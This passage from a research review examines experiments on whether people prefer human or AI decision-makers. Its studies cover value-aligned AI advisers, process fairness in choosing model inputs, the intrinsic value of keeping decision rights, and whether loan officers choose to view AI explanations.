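People may also choose one decision-maker and then prefer the decisions of the other. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), Chugunova and Luhan had 192 participants, nearly all students, earn money through a coin toss, a counting task and an intelligence puzzle. They then paired the participants and let each one choose whether a person with no stake in the result or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's earnings. The algorithm used several hundred people's answers to an earlier survey about what would be fair. Each participant made this choice for six pairings.

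Participants chose the algorithm about 64% of the time. The researchers had expected it to appeal mainly to people who feared a biased human, so they told some participants that the human would know which of two paintings each person preferred. Even trivial information like this can make people favour their own group. Telling participants this made no difference to their choices.

Afterwards, participants saw each decision and learned who had made it. They rated human decisions as 0.24 points fairer on a seven-point scale and were also slightly more satisfied with them. Unlike the letters or the loan estimates, these decisions were not identical, so the researchers adjusted statistically for how much money people gained or lost. The difference in fairness was only marginally significant. In another analysis that included people who had not been able to choose, it fell to 0.12 and was no longer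 significant.

Features of the decisions themselves mattered more. Fairness ratings fell by 1.38 points when a decision followed no consistent principle, such as equal shares or reward for effort. Of the algorithm's decisions, 13% were inconsistent in this way, compared with 3% of the human ones. The algorithm treated the money from each task separately, with probabilities based on the survey answers, so it could split one sum equally and leave another untouched for no apparent reason. Participants disliked inconsistency about equally whether it came from the algorithm or a person.

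The original choice can also be interpreted in more than one way. Participants chose between one stranger's opinion and a method based on the views of several hundred people. Someone could prefer the method because it seemed more representative, and might have liked a vote by those several hundred people just as much. Chugunova and Luhan found that people's willingness to take risks did not predict their choice. This counts against the idea that they were avoiding the risk of an eccentric individual, but it doesn't show that they wanted a machine.

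Even so, anyone who had seen only the fairness ratings would have predicted the wrong choice. People choose between decision-makers based only on what they expect from each, but they rate fairness after seeing a particular division of money. Ratings of identical decisions may therefore poorly predict which system people would choose.

### What people learn from a label

The labels "human" and "AI" tell people who made a decision, but they also change what people believe about it. In an experiment on traffic policing by Miller and Keiser, cited by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, Black participants preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer when they saw a picture suggesting that the local force had too few Black officers. The human label suggested bias in that case, whereas in Lee's hiring scenario it suggested good judgment. A preference for human decisions in one setting may therefore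 mostly reflect what people think of the humans in that setting.

Sometimes a person's involvement is part of the result. Lee's participants thought a manager's evaluation could make an employee feel good because it brought social recognition, but they found evaluation by a machine dehumanising. An employee who gets the same score from a computer has not earned a manager's approval, so the two results are the same only if the score is all that matters.

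The problem is worse when the matched result is a piece of writing. Researchers can give all participants the same message of sympathy, telling half that a friend wrote it and half that an AI did. Readers can judge the words for themselves, but a message of sympathy is valuable partly because someone took the trouble to write it. Readers who are told that an AI wrote it may reasonably doubt how much the friend meant it, since the friend may have spent only a few seconds on it.

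If readers then like the message less, they do care about process, because the words have not changed. But they care about the sender's effort and sincerity, and a better explanation of how the AI chose its words would not restore either. With a business report, the label raises a more practical doubt, because a colleague who admits to using AI may have checked the figures less carefully, and the reader cannot tell from the text. Here the label lowers the expected value of the outcome, which is the first term of the formula.

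Researchers could separate these reactions by varying effort and origin independently. They could tell some readers that the friend had copied the message of sympathy from a card, and others that the friend had spent half an hour revising an AI's draft. If readers preferred the revised draft, effort would matter more to them than whether a machine was involved. For the report, researchers could tell everyone that an independent expert had checked every figure. Any remaining dislike of the AI label would then be less likely to come from worries about hidden mistakes.

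Even a clean measure of the preference for humans would reveal little about how people choose between two AI systems. One person may object to any machine deciding about refugees, whether or not it gives reasons, while another may accept machines but care a great deal about the reasons. Comparing automated letters with signed ones can't distinguish these two people, so the comparison among automated letters is more informative here. But the automated letters differed in how much they explained, and the explained decisions followed the same rule. To learn whether people care about the reasons themselves, researchers have to compare AI systems that reach the same conclusion on different grounds.

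## The same advice given for different reasons

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) compares AI advisers that give the same advice for different reasons. It distinguishes decision alignment, where an adviser recommends the option a person's values favour, from reason alignment, where it argues from those values. An adviser can have either one without the other.

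The researchers recruited 121 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants first completed a questionnaire that measured how much they valued things like loyalty to friends, personal success, independence and security. They then read eight everyday dilemmas that each set two of these values against each other. In one, the user's best friend, Maya, is anxious about her 30th birthday party, but the user is burned out and behind on a presentation for Monday. The user must choose between going to the party out of loyalty and staying home to prepare for the sake of personal success.

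For each dilemma, a language model wrote four replies, arguing for each option from each value. Participants saw three of them, chosen according to their questionnaire scores. Someone who valued loyalty above achievement would have seen the first three replies in this table:

| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fully aligned | Go to the party | Maya has always been there for you and should not face this alone |
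| Decision-aligned | Go to the party | Keeping a demanding commitment shows discipline and builds your reputation |
| Reason-aligned | Stay home | You would be too drained to be good company, and the friendship needs care you can sustain |
| Not shown | Stay home | The presentation is a test of your competence |

Participants read the three replies side by side and chose the adviser they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision. Each adviser was named after a colour and kept the same role in all eight dilemmas.

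### Why the opposite advice won

Participants chose the reason-aligned adviser 40% of the time, the fully aligned one 31% and the decision-aligned one 29%. People therefore seem to like an AI that shares their values but recommends the opposite of what those values favour. Only the reason-aligned adviser recommended the other option, so this result does not show that people care about the AI's reasons.

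To isolate the effect of reasons, we have to compare the two advisers that made the same recommendation. The table gives the differences in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column covers a later part of the study, in which participants chose advisers for new tasks.

| Comparison | What differs | Whom to ask | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully aligned minus decision-aligned | Reasons | +1.9 (−3.7 to 7.2) | +4.9 (−4.2 to 13.9) |
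| Fully aligned minus reason-aligned | Decision | −8.3 (−13.7 to −2.7) | +6.0 (−2.6 to 14.6) |
| Reason-aligned minus decision-aligned | Both | +10.1 (3.9 to 16.2) | −1.1 (−9.7 to 7.4) |

Matching a participant's reasons had no detectable effect when the decision was held fixed. The reason-aligned adviser led the decision-aligned one by 10.1 points. Changing the decision while keeping the reasons accounts for 8.3 of those points, and changing the reasons while keeping the decision accounts for 1.9 (the two figures don't add up exactly because of rounding).

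The 40% could even have come from people who paid no attention to reasons. Suppose participants cared only about the recommendation, and 60% of the time agreed with the option their values favoured. The two advisers that recommended that option would get about 30% each, and the reason-aligned adviser, which did not recommend it, would get the other 40%. Park and colleagues found almost exactly these figures.

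This explanation is possible because the researchers never asked participants what they would do. They inferred it from the questionnaire, and acknowledge that they may have inferred it wrongly. A person can value loyalty more than achievement in general and still think that someone exhausted should skip a party. That person would have agreed with the adviser who made the "opposite" decision. Agreement does seem to matter in other research. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* reports that people responded better to an AI's moral verdicts when these matched their own beliefs.

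Park and colleagues suggest instead that people seek advice partly to consider alternatives, and welcome a challenge that starts from values they hold. Another possibility is that people like being given a good reason to act in their own interest. Most participants (88%) put caring values above success and power. In the dilemmas that set these values against each other, their reason-aligned adviser therefore recommended the self-interested option for unselfish reasons. It told them to take a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics to improve it from inside, or to charge a friend for playing at her charity event so that resentment would not spoil the friendship. Participants preferred the reason-aligned adviser more strongly in these dilemmas, though this finding was exploratory.

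The fourth reply would have helped to separate these explanations. Each recommendation would have had two advisers, so support would have been split on both sides instead of only one. Participants who wanted to stay home could also have chosen whether to do so for Maya's sake or for their career. A strong preference for the first would have shown that reasons matter, at least to people about to disappoint a friend. The published study compares reasons only for the advice that participants' values favoured. For this test, the researchers would also have needed to ask participants for their own decision before showing them any replies.

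The small difference of 1.9 points does not show that people are indifferent to reasons, either. The interval includes an effect of 7 points, almost as large as the measured effect of the decision. The reasons may also have been too similar. When the researchers tested the replies on other people, these readers could usually tell which value a single reply appealed to. But when they compared two replies that recommended the same option, they rated the difference in reasons at only 3.02 on a scale from 1 (same reason) to 5 (clearly different). In one dilemma, a fitness instructor wonders whether to keep teaching balanced strength or switch to a fashionable programme. One reply defends the current classes as the instructor's own professional judgment and another defends them as steady training that clients can trust, and a reader could easily accept both reasons.

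### Choosing an adviser for new tasks

Reasons should matter more when people choose an adviser for decisions they have not yet seen. Someone who attends a party to protect their reputation may stay away when nobody would notice, so knowing the reason helps predict what they will do next. Similarly, *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that trusting an agent with any problem that might arise requires its values to match one's own almost perfectly, while delegating a particular task can be sensible even if their values differ considerably.

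In the last part of their study, Park and colleagues asked participants which of the three advisers, if any, they would use for new tasks. For six tasks, such as apologising to a friend, dividing $1,000 among charities and choosing job candidates, participants said which adviser they would consult and which they would allow to act for them. For five other situations, they could let an adviser draft a message for them to review. They did not see what any adviser would recommend.

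The reason-aligned adviser lost its lead on the new tasks. Among the 114 people who chose at least one adviser for these tasks, preferences shifted by 12.9 points from the reason-aligned adviser towards the fully aligned one. Park and colleagues suggest that people may pay more attention to an adviser's decisions when it will act for them. But none of the differences between advisers on the new tasks was statistically significant. When participants chose one to act for them, each adviser got about a third of the choices, which would also happen if people had little idea how the advisers differed. Participants also no longer saw a recommendation they could agree with, so the reason-aligned adviser could not benefit from being the only one to recommend its option.

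Participants may have found it hard to learn what each adviser stood for. The researchers defined the advisers by each participant's own ranking of values, so an adviser did not necessarily have a recognisable character. For a participant who ranked loyalty above achievement and conformity above independence, the decision-aligned adviser would appeal to achievement in one dilemma and independence in another. The reminder available during the new tasks also listed each adviser's decisions, which may have distracted participants from the reasons.

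The researchers analysed 95 participants' explanations of which adviser they liked best overall, and 31 mentioned a match with their own thinking, values or choices. Of those 31, nine had chosen the fully aligned adviser, twelve the decision-aligned one and ten the reason-aligned one, so the match people felt evidently differed somewhat from the one the researchers had designed.

The clearest result on the new tasks was that participants were more likely to refuse any AI when it would do more for them. They refused all three advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about drafting and 38% of choices about letting an adviser act. The rise from 12% to 38% is especially informative because both figures come from the same six tasks. It may reflect a wish to make one's own decisions, but it also has a simple instrumental explanation, since a person can ignore bad advice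 about an apology but cannot take back a bad apology that an AI has already sent.

People with stronger priorities among the competing values, measured by how far apart they rated them, refused drafts more often. When the researchers divided participants into three groups on this measure, 16% of the lowest group refused a draft, compared with 41% of the highest. An adviser's values should matter most to people with strong priorities, yet they were less willing to use even advisers built to share their values. They may have doubted that an AI has values to share. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethics, participants often refused to credit a robot adviser for its moral reasoning even when its advice matched their own thinking.

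Such doubts would have been reasonable here, because the stated reasons did not produce the recommendations. The language model received the option and the value first and then wrote an argument connecting them. *Justifiability and AI* separates normative reasons, which would justify a decision, from motivating reasons, which actually led to it. Park and colleagues varied only the normative reasons, so their experiment shows how people respond to a justification, but not how they would respond if they knew that two systems had reached the same decision by different reasoning. Keswani and colleagues' survey on human-like reasoning did describe systems that reasoned differently, but these were equal only in overall accuracy and may not have reached the same decisions.

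### Judging a system by its inputs

It is easier to establish which inputs a simple model uses than to establish its reasons. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, used this fact to put a number on the fairness of a process. They define a model's process fairness as the share of people who think that every one of its inputs is fair to use:

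process fairness = (people who accept every input) / (people asked)

In an invented example, 90 of 100 people accept the use of a defendant's prior offences, 50 accept the use of age, and 48 accept both. A model that uses only prior offences scores 0.90, and one that uses both scores 0.48. Adding an input can never raise the score, because the score counts only people who accept every input.

The researchers applied the measure to two datasets. One concerned whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend, and the other whether people the New York police stopped were carrying an illegal weapon. For each dataset, 200 crowd workers judged the inputs one at a time. They said whether using an input was fair, whether it would be fair if it made predictions more accurate, and whether it would be fair if it made one group, such as African Americans, more likely to be wrongly labelled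 high-risk.

The second question helps separate instrumental objections from others. A person who objects to an input because it seems irrelevant should withdraw the objection on learning that it improves accuracy. Someone who still objects must have another reason, such as privacy or the belief that people should not suffer for things they cannot control. Approval was higher when an input improved accuracy and much lower when it increased the disparity between groups, but the inputs ranked in the same order. For predictions of reoffending, people were most willing to accept the current charge and prior offences, less willing to accept juvenile offences, and least willing to accept age, sex and race.

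The researchers removed the under 5% of respondents who approved of an input but rejected it if it improved accuracy, or who disapproved of it but accepted it if it increased disparity. After that, accuracy could only raise approval and disparity could only lower it, so only the size of the changes in approval is informative. Very conservative respondents found the inputs fairer than very liberal ones did, and a disparity between groups reduced approval more among liberals.

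Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then tested how much accuracy a model would lose if its process were fairer. They trained a model on each of the 512 possible combinations of the nine inputs about defendants and found the most accurate one at each level of process fairness. Only the model with no inputs, which makes the same prediction for everyone, had a perfect fairness score. Allowing the number of prior offences raised accuracy sharply, and adding details of the charge raised it slightly. The next sharp gain came when the required share of people who accepted every input fell to 45%. At that point the best model dropped several widely accepted inputs and used age along with prior offences.

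The 30 inputs in the police data allow over a billion combinations, too many to try them all. The researchers could use a fast approximate method because each added objectionable input tends to lead fewer additional people to reject the model, since someone who already rejects it for using race cannot reject it again for using sex. In the cases they could check, the approximate solutions were close to the best ones.

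In both datasets, the models with high process fairness also had similar error rates for white and non-white people. The inputs that people accepted happened to reveal little about race, and the researchers warn that this need not be true elsewhere. Some of the link is automatic, because a model that makes the same prediction for everyone has no gap in error rates between groups. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) provides a counterexample. When the researchers trained a model on biased data and gave the sensitive attribute no weight, the model scored at or near the maximum for procedural fairness, but its outcomes still differed between groups.

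The 2018 measure depends only on which inputs a model uses, so a model that gives age a tiny weight scores the same as one that relies almost entirely on age. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) proposes a measure that avoids this problem by estimating how much each input contributes to the model's decisions. The 2018 measure is still useful here because, unlike the 2024 one, it is based on people's judgments of what is fair.

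The crowd workers judged inputs and did not choose between models either. The researchers calculated afterwards how much accuracy would be lost without certain inputs. The results show that many people object to certain inputs even when these improve predictions, but they do not show how many extra errors people would accept to have those inputs removed. The workers were also judging decisions about other people, and a defendant whose age counted in his favour might think it quite fair to use age.

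### Delegating to a system with the same priorities

Experts in medical triage often disagree about whom to treat first, and there may be no single right answer. When there is none, an AI's priorities matter and can't be judged by accuracy alone. In *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, Summerville, de Visser and colleagues (2025) studied such decisions with crowd workers and experts in military triage. According to Keswani and colleagues, both groups were more likely to trust an AI, and to delegate to it, when they thought it made medical decisions as they would.

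This supports the view that people want a delegate who shares their priorities, but it does not separate reasons from decisions, as Park and colleagues tried to. A system that ranks patients by a medic's own principles will usually pick the same patients as the medic, so the medic may trust it for its principles or simply for its choices. A sharper test would include a system that picks the same patients for reasons the medic rejects, such as treating the most badly wounded soldier first because he is an officer.

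The research has a practical purpose. Slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues on the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's In the Moment programme describe modelling how experts make difficult decisions and then setting an AI to decide in the same way. Kitware, a contractor on the programme, reports in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that the programme's first phase increased trust and willingness to delegate in triage. Kitware has an interest in that finding, though the finding agrees with the result from Summerville and colleagues.

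People may accept a decision-maker that weighs a consideration differently than they do, but refuse one that counts something they think should not count at all. Keswani and colleagues cite a study by Borders and colleagues in which military medics were willing to delegate to other medics who would take more or less personal risk than they would, within a professional range. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who favoured patients from his own group. These judgments were about human colleagues, but they resemble the crowd workers' judgments about inputs.

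### Forgiving a decision because of its reasons

Reasons may also affect how people respond after a system has done something they think is wrong. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* (Phillips and Malle, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants, about robots that had to break one norm to follow another. The experiments compared explanations of why the robot acted with justifications, which also identified the norms and values that the action upheld. Justifications reduced disapproval and restored trust more than explanations did, even among people who disagreed with what the robot had done.

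This is better evidence that reasons matter than a preference for a like-minded delegate is, because the people who disagreed with the action could not have been responding to a decision they liked. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* proposes that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. The finding also limits that principle, since a justification given afterwards should have made no difference if only outcomes counted.

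Other experiments with robots have found less benefit. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), a human or robot partner encountered a hazard, then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Admitting an error restored every aspect of trust. The mission explanation restored belief in the partner's ability but not in its benevolence or integrity, for humans and robots alike. People may have seen the error as a weakness and the choice as a sign of what the partner cared about. *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* compared robots that explained morally ambiguous behaviour as good, logical, normal, or serving themselves or others. The explanations had little effect on moral judgments or trust. When participants watched the robot on video, it made no apparent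 difference whether its explanation matched their own view of the behaviour.

The value named in a justification may explain some of this disagreement. Putting a mission ahead of safety is a reason, but it doesn't reassure the person who has to follow the same partner down the next road. Phillips and Malle conclude that people blame a robot for the particular action while crediting it with a general ability to make trustworthy decisions. If that is right, part of a justification's value is instrumental, because it helps people predict what the robot will do next, even though the action they are judging is already over.

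## What people pay for and what they choose not to see

People give up nothing by saying they prefer an adviser that argues from loyalty, so they may overstate the preference. Economists avoid this hypothetical bias by making people pay for the process they want. Because people also pay for better outcomes, a researcher has to measure how much the same person values the outcome and subtract that from the payment.

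### The price of deciding for oneself

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, devised a way to do this subtraction. They paired participants in a Zurich laboratory, one as the "principal" and the other as the "agent". The principal starts with the right to run a project and can keep that right or pass it to the agent. Whoever runs the project chooses between two versions, one usually better for the principal and the other for the agent. That person also chooses and pays for an effort level, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds.

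The principal names the lowest effort at which she would let the agent run the project, without knowing what effort he has chosen. He gets the project if his effort is at least that high. If she names too low a figure, she risks handing over a project she would rather keep, and too high a figure risks the reverse. Her best answer is therefore the effort at which she does not mind who runs the project, regardless of what she expects the agent to do.

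In one of the games, success pays the principal 220 points if she runs the project and 190 if the agent does, and failure pays her 100. An effort of *E* costs 0.01*E*² points. Suppose she would put in an effort of 60, at a cost of 36 points. Her average earnings are then:

- if she keeps the project: 0.6 × 184 + 0.4 × 64 = 136
- if the agent runs it with an effort of 40: 0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100 = 136
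- if the agent runs it with an effort of 60: 0.6 × 190 + 0.4 × 100 = 154

A principal who cared only about her average earnings would hand over the project for an effort of 40. If she requires 60, she treats 136 points when she makes the decision as equal to 154 points when she doesn't, so making the decision is worth 18 points to her.

Most people do not value a gamble at its average, so Bartling and colleagues also needed each principal's own valuation. Later in the session, they turned her choices in each game into two plain lotteries. The "control lottery" had the payoffs she would face if she kept the project, and the "delegation lottery" had those she would face if the agent put in exactly the effort she had asked for. She saw the lotteries in random order, with no mention of projects or agents, and stated the smallest certain sum she would accept instead of each one. The computer then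 drew a sum at random. She received that sum if it was at least as high as her stated price, and otherwise she played the lottery. Under this rule, an honest price is the best one to state. The value of the decision right is then

value of deciding = price of delegation lottery − price of control lottery

The 69 principals priced the delegation lotteries 16.7% higher on average, and 83% of them put a positive value on deciding. Doubling all the payoffs roughly doubled this value, so it was not just a fixed sum for the fun of taking part. The value was also higher when the principal and the agent wanted similar things. The method had already subtracted the instrumental reason for keeping control, which is stronger when the agent wants something different.

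Some participants might have believed that they were luckier than other people. To check, the researchers offered to sell principals the right to roll the dice that settled their own payoffs, and 91% would pay nothing for it. Misunderstanding is harder to rule out. The agent never saw how much effort the principal demanded, but a principal who thought a high demand would make him work harder would appear to value the decision. The researchers explained how to find the point of indifference, showed the two sets of payoffs side by side and let principals revise their answers. This makes large mistakes unlikely, but principals may still have asked for slightly too much. The size of the premium also depends on how it is measured. In average earnings, the delegation lotteries were worth only 7.1% more than the control lotteries.

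### When the delegate is a machine

A principal may keep a decision because she enjoys having power over the agent, does not want another person to interfere, or wants to carry out her own plan. Only the last reason applies when the agent is a computer program with nobody behind it. *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) therefore repeated the experiment in France and Japan with three kinds of agent: a person, a program, and a program acting for a person who had no say but received the agent's earnings. It analysed the choices of 274 principals.

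People still paid to keep the decision when the agent was a program. Deciding for themselves was worth 36.5 points to the French participants and 40.9 to the Japanese ones. Neither power nor independence from other people added significantly to that value in either country. The estimates for Japan imply that deciding was worth about 19 points when the agent was a person, less than half as much as when it was a program. In France, the two values were similar.

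The program was a poor stand-in for an AI system because its effort was set at random. *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) used algorithms with a stated success rate. On each trial, the 50 participants had to pick one of two shapes. In half the experiment the right shape won £10, and in the other half the wrong one lost £10. The shapes followed no rule, so participants were right half the time. They could instead let an algorithm choose, after seeing its success rate and fee.

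Handing the choice to the algorithm would have paid better on half the trials, but participants did so only about 29% of the time. When they made a mistake, it was almost always to keep the choice. They kept it 47% of the time when the algorithm was the better option, and handed it over only 5% of the time when the algorithm was the worse option. These mistakes cost them about £0.70 per decision. Participants also estimated their own accuracy, and overconfidence did not explain the result.

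People who are reluctant to delegate a choice to an algorithm might be just as reluctant to delegate it to a person, so none of this shows that they dislike algorithms. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which each participant could delegate to an AI or to a human. Participants delegated too little to either one, even after learning that it performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) also found, across two experiments with 5,639 participants, that more people wanted to delegate a moral decision to an AI than to a human.

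These findings seem to contradict the many surveys and experiments in which people preferred human decision-makers, but the participants faced different choices. In those studies, they mostly compared an official or a manager with a machine, and would not have made the decision themselves in either case. Here the main alternative to the AI was deciding for oneself. A person who refuses to let an AI choose her investments may want to choose them herself, and would turn down a human adviser too. Unless a study also tests whether people would accept a human adviser, a researcher could easily mistake a wish for autonomy for a dislike of AI.

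*Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, an earlier paper by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, varied how much participants earned by ceding control to an algorithm, which shows how much money it takes to change their minds. Participants were more willing to rely on the algorithm once they knew how well it performed.

### Two percentage points of control

People may also accept much less than full control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked participants to predict how high school students had ranked on a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. Participants could base their bonus on their own predictions or on a statistical model's, knowing that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

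In the first study, with 288 people, only 32% of those who had to accept the model's predictions unchanged chose to use it. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule 10 of its 20 predictions. Those who could make changes also earned more, because more of them used the model and it predicted better than they did.

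The second study, with 816 people, varied how much participants could adjust the model. When they could not adjust it, 47% of participants chose the model, compared with 71% when they could adjust it by 10 percentiles, 71% by 5, and 68% by 2.

An adjustment of 2 percentiles can correct very little. If a participant moved every prediction 2 percentiles in the right direction, the average error would fall from 17.5 to 15.5 at best, and the payment rule gave the same 20-cent bonus for both. The model's error on a particular set of students could be higher or lower than its average, so a small adjustment might sometimes earn someone a higher bonus. Even so, people who wanted only to correct errors would seem to have little reason to find 2 percentiles almost as attractive as 10.

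This resembles the experiment in which job seekers valued an appeal equally at every error rate, and it has a similar weakness. Each participant saw only one limit, so 2 percentiles may have seemed useful to someone who had not seen the 10-percentile limit. People may also have overestimated how well they could spot the model's mistakes. But most did not use all the control they had. Those who could adjust the predictions by 2 percentiles moved them by an average of 1.33.

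In a supplementary study, people were also more willing to use a previous participant's predictions if they could modify them, so the wish to adjust predictions is not specific to algorithms. Control can also change beliefs. In the third study, people who had been free to modify the model's predictions were more likely to think the model was better than they were. Some control over a system may therefore raise both *b* and *w*(*P*) in the formula.

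### Looking at the prediction and skipping the reasons

People need an explanation to know what a decision rests on, although an explanation alone gives them no control. In a survey by Nussberger and colleagues, most respondents called explanations important. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) tested whether people look at an explanation when it is one click away and the decision is real.

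Participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender. An AI had classified one of the two applicants, both unemployed, as low risk and the other as high risk. Under the study's registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), a participant could approve a $10,000 loan for both applicants or for only one. If the researchers randomly drew that participant's response, it alone would determine what the lender did. Only some participants received a bonus that depended on repayment.

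According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, roughly 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% of those offered a free explanation chose to see it. The gap is large, though the two figures may partly describe different people, because Chan planned to let only a quarter of the participants decide whether to see the scores.

The bonus tied to repayment made people more likely to look at the prediction and less likely to look at the explanation. The difference was largest when a message had told them that the explanation might involve race and gender. In one version that drew attention to fairness, people with the bonus were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than people without it.

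The bonus made the risk scores more attractive but not the explanations. Besides helping to predict repayment, an explanation could reveal that the AI had marked an applicant down for being a woman or not being white. Participants who learned this were more likely to override the AI, even though its recommendation would make the most profit. A loan officer with a bonus at stake could therefore expect the explanation to make her choose between losing money and knowingly going along with discrimination. She could avoid that choice by following the AI without opening the explanation.

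Chan tested this account by changing what the explanations could reveal. For some participants, the applicants differed in whether their phone number was odd or even, and their race and gender did not appear. The explanation took about as much effort to read, and the bonus was still at stake, but the explanation could no longer reveal discrimination by race or gender. The difference between people with and without the bonus almost disappeared. It also shrank when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial. General laziness or a dislike of technical detail cannot easily account for this pattern, because either should have had the same effect whichever details participants saw.

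The result suggests that people can skip an explanation and still care about process. A loan officer who saw nothing wrong with penalising women would have no reason to avoid finding out that the AI did so. Officers who avoid the explanation so as not to find this out care enough about the grounds for the decision to be uncomfortable knowing them, but not enough to risk the bonus. Some may have worried less about their conscience than about how they would look to the researchers. An organisation could therefore offer explanations, as some laws require, and find that the staff it pays by results don't open them.

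However, avoidance explains only a small part of the skipping. More than half of the participants skipped the explanation, but the bonus raised skipping by only about 10 percentage points in the version where fairness was prominent. The others who skipped it may have been indifferent, may have wanted to finish quickly, since even a free explanation takes time to read, or may have wanted to make a good decision without realising that the explanation would help.

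### A price that fell when it should have risen

Chan's second experiment provides evidence for the last possibility. Participants predicted whether a borrower had repaid a loan. An AI had labelled the borrower a high risk, and participants could see a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. They said how much they would pay for an explanation of whether the gap was the reason for the label. They then received a free private note revealing that the borrower had spent those two years on a full-time professional course, and priced the explanation again.

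The note should have made the explanation more useful. Suppose, for example, that a borrower with this label has a 70% chance of defaulting, whether the AI based the label on the gap or on something else. A participant should then predict a default either way, so the explanation cannot make the prediction more accurate.

Now suppose the participant reads the note and thinks it equally likely that the AI relied on the gap or on something else. If it relied on the gap, the label is misleading, because the AI treated a student as someone who had lost a job, and the true chance of default might be only 30% (all figures here are invented). If it relied on something else, the chance might be 80%. Without the explanation, the participant faces an average chance of 55%, predicts a default and is right 55% of the time. With the explanation, the participant predicts repayment in the first case and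 default in the second, and is right 75% of the time on average. The explanation added nothing before, but now it improves accuracy by 20 percentage points.

Participants' willingness to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose by 23.7%, but only when Chan walked them through the reasoning. Many evidently did not work out for themselves that they could combine the note with the explanation. Perhaps they felt the note had already answered their question, since both concerned the same gap in the borrower's employment.

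Low demand for explanations is therefore weak evidence that they are useless, even to the people who turn them down. A doctor who knows something about a patient that an AI system doesn't is in much the same position as these participants. She needs to learn whether the system relied on a fact she knows is misleading, but she may feel at that point that she no longer needs its explanation.

The guidance may have raised prices partly because participants took it as a sign that the explanation was worth buying. Repetition could also have lowered prices, because participants always priced the explanation first without the note and then with it, and they may have been less curious the second time. But people who received guidance followed the same order and their prices rose, so repetition alone can't explain the difference between the groups.

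### Curiosity, control and usefulness

People can also buy an explanation they do not expect to use. The registered design for the second experiment in *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025) separates three reasons for paying by varying when participants would see the explanation. Half of the planned 1,000 participants would see it before making their prediction, and half only after their prediction was final. The price would come from the same kind of random draw that Bartling and colleagues had used for their lotteries, so answering honestly was in participants' interest.

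| When the buyer sees the explanation | Private note | Reasons to pay |
|---|---|---|
| After the prediction | No | Curiosity |
| Before the prediction | No | Curiosity, sense of control |
| Before the prediction | Yes | Curiosity, sense of control, usefulness |

An explanation that arrives too late cannot improve the prediction or the bonus, so the price in the first row is a fairly direct measure of *w*(*P*). Lind, Kanfer and Earley used the same idea in their experiment, where some students gave their opinion only after the experimenter had set their goal. The late group also provides a check on repetition. The note cannot make a late explanation useful for the prediction, so if the price fell as much in this group as in the other, the fall would have little to do with people failing to see that the explanation was useful.

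The difference between the first two rows is harder to interpret. Chan attributes it to a sense of control. That interpretation requires participants to believe that the explanation won't improve their prediction until they have the note. But someone might hope the explanation will reveal an obvious flaw in the AI, which is an instrumental reason to want it. To separate the two motives, the researchers would have to ask buyers how much they expected their accuracy to improve. The registry entry dates from September 2025, when the experiment was still under way, and reports no results. The published findings on the note and the guidance concern usefulness, so they don't show how much people would pay out of curiosity or for a sense of control.

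### Paying for advice that comes with an explanation

In an earlier experiment, people paid more for advice when it came with an explanation, but the design makes it difficult to say what they were paying for. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (Ben David, Resheff and Tron, 2021), 449 people ran a virtual lemonade stand for two weeks of game time. Each day, players saw a weather forecast and decided how many cups to make. From the third day, an adviser recommended a number. Every group got advice of the same quality, but the wording differed. Some players read only that an algorithm recommended, say, six cups. Others also read that the recommendation drew on several years of data from lemonade stands, and some of these were told which other information the algorithm used or that it was 90% certain.

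Near the end, the researchers told players that the advice would no longer be free and asked what they would pay to keep it. Players who had received no explanation offered an average of 1.005 coins, and those who had received any of the explanations offered 1.774, or 76.5% more. A coin was worth only two US cents, so the explanations added about a cent and a half to the average offer.

The players were pricing the advice, and they may have paid more because the explanations led them to expect better advice. This is most obvious for the version that claimed 90% certainty, which is a statement about performance. But even a mention of several years of data suggests that the advice has some basis. Players learned almost nothing from that mention about how the algorithm had arrived at six cups, yet it raised the price about as much as the more detailed versions did, so it may have worked mainly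 as a sign of quality.

The players' reactions to a mistake support this reading. On the seventh day, the adviser recommended ten cups and nobody bought any. Acceptance of the advice then fell by 41% among players who had received no explanation, but by only 16% among those who knew which information the algorithm used and 21% among those who had read that it was 90% certain. Before the mistake, when the advice was perfect for several days, the explanations had made little difference to how many people followed it. The claim of 90% certainty had discouraged some people from following it. Players seem to have relied on the explanations most when they had reason to doubt the adviser.

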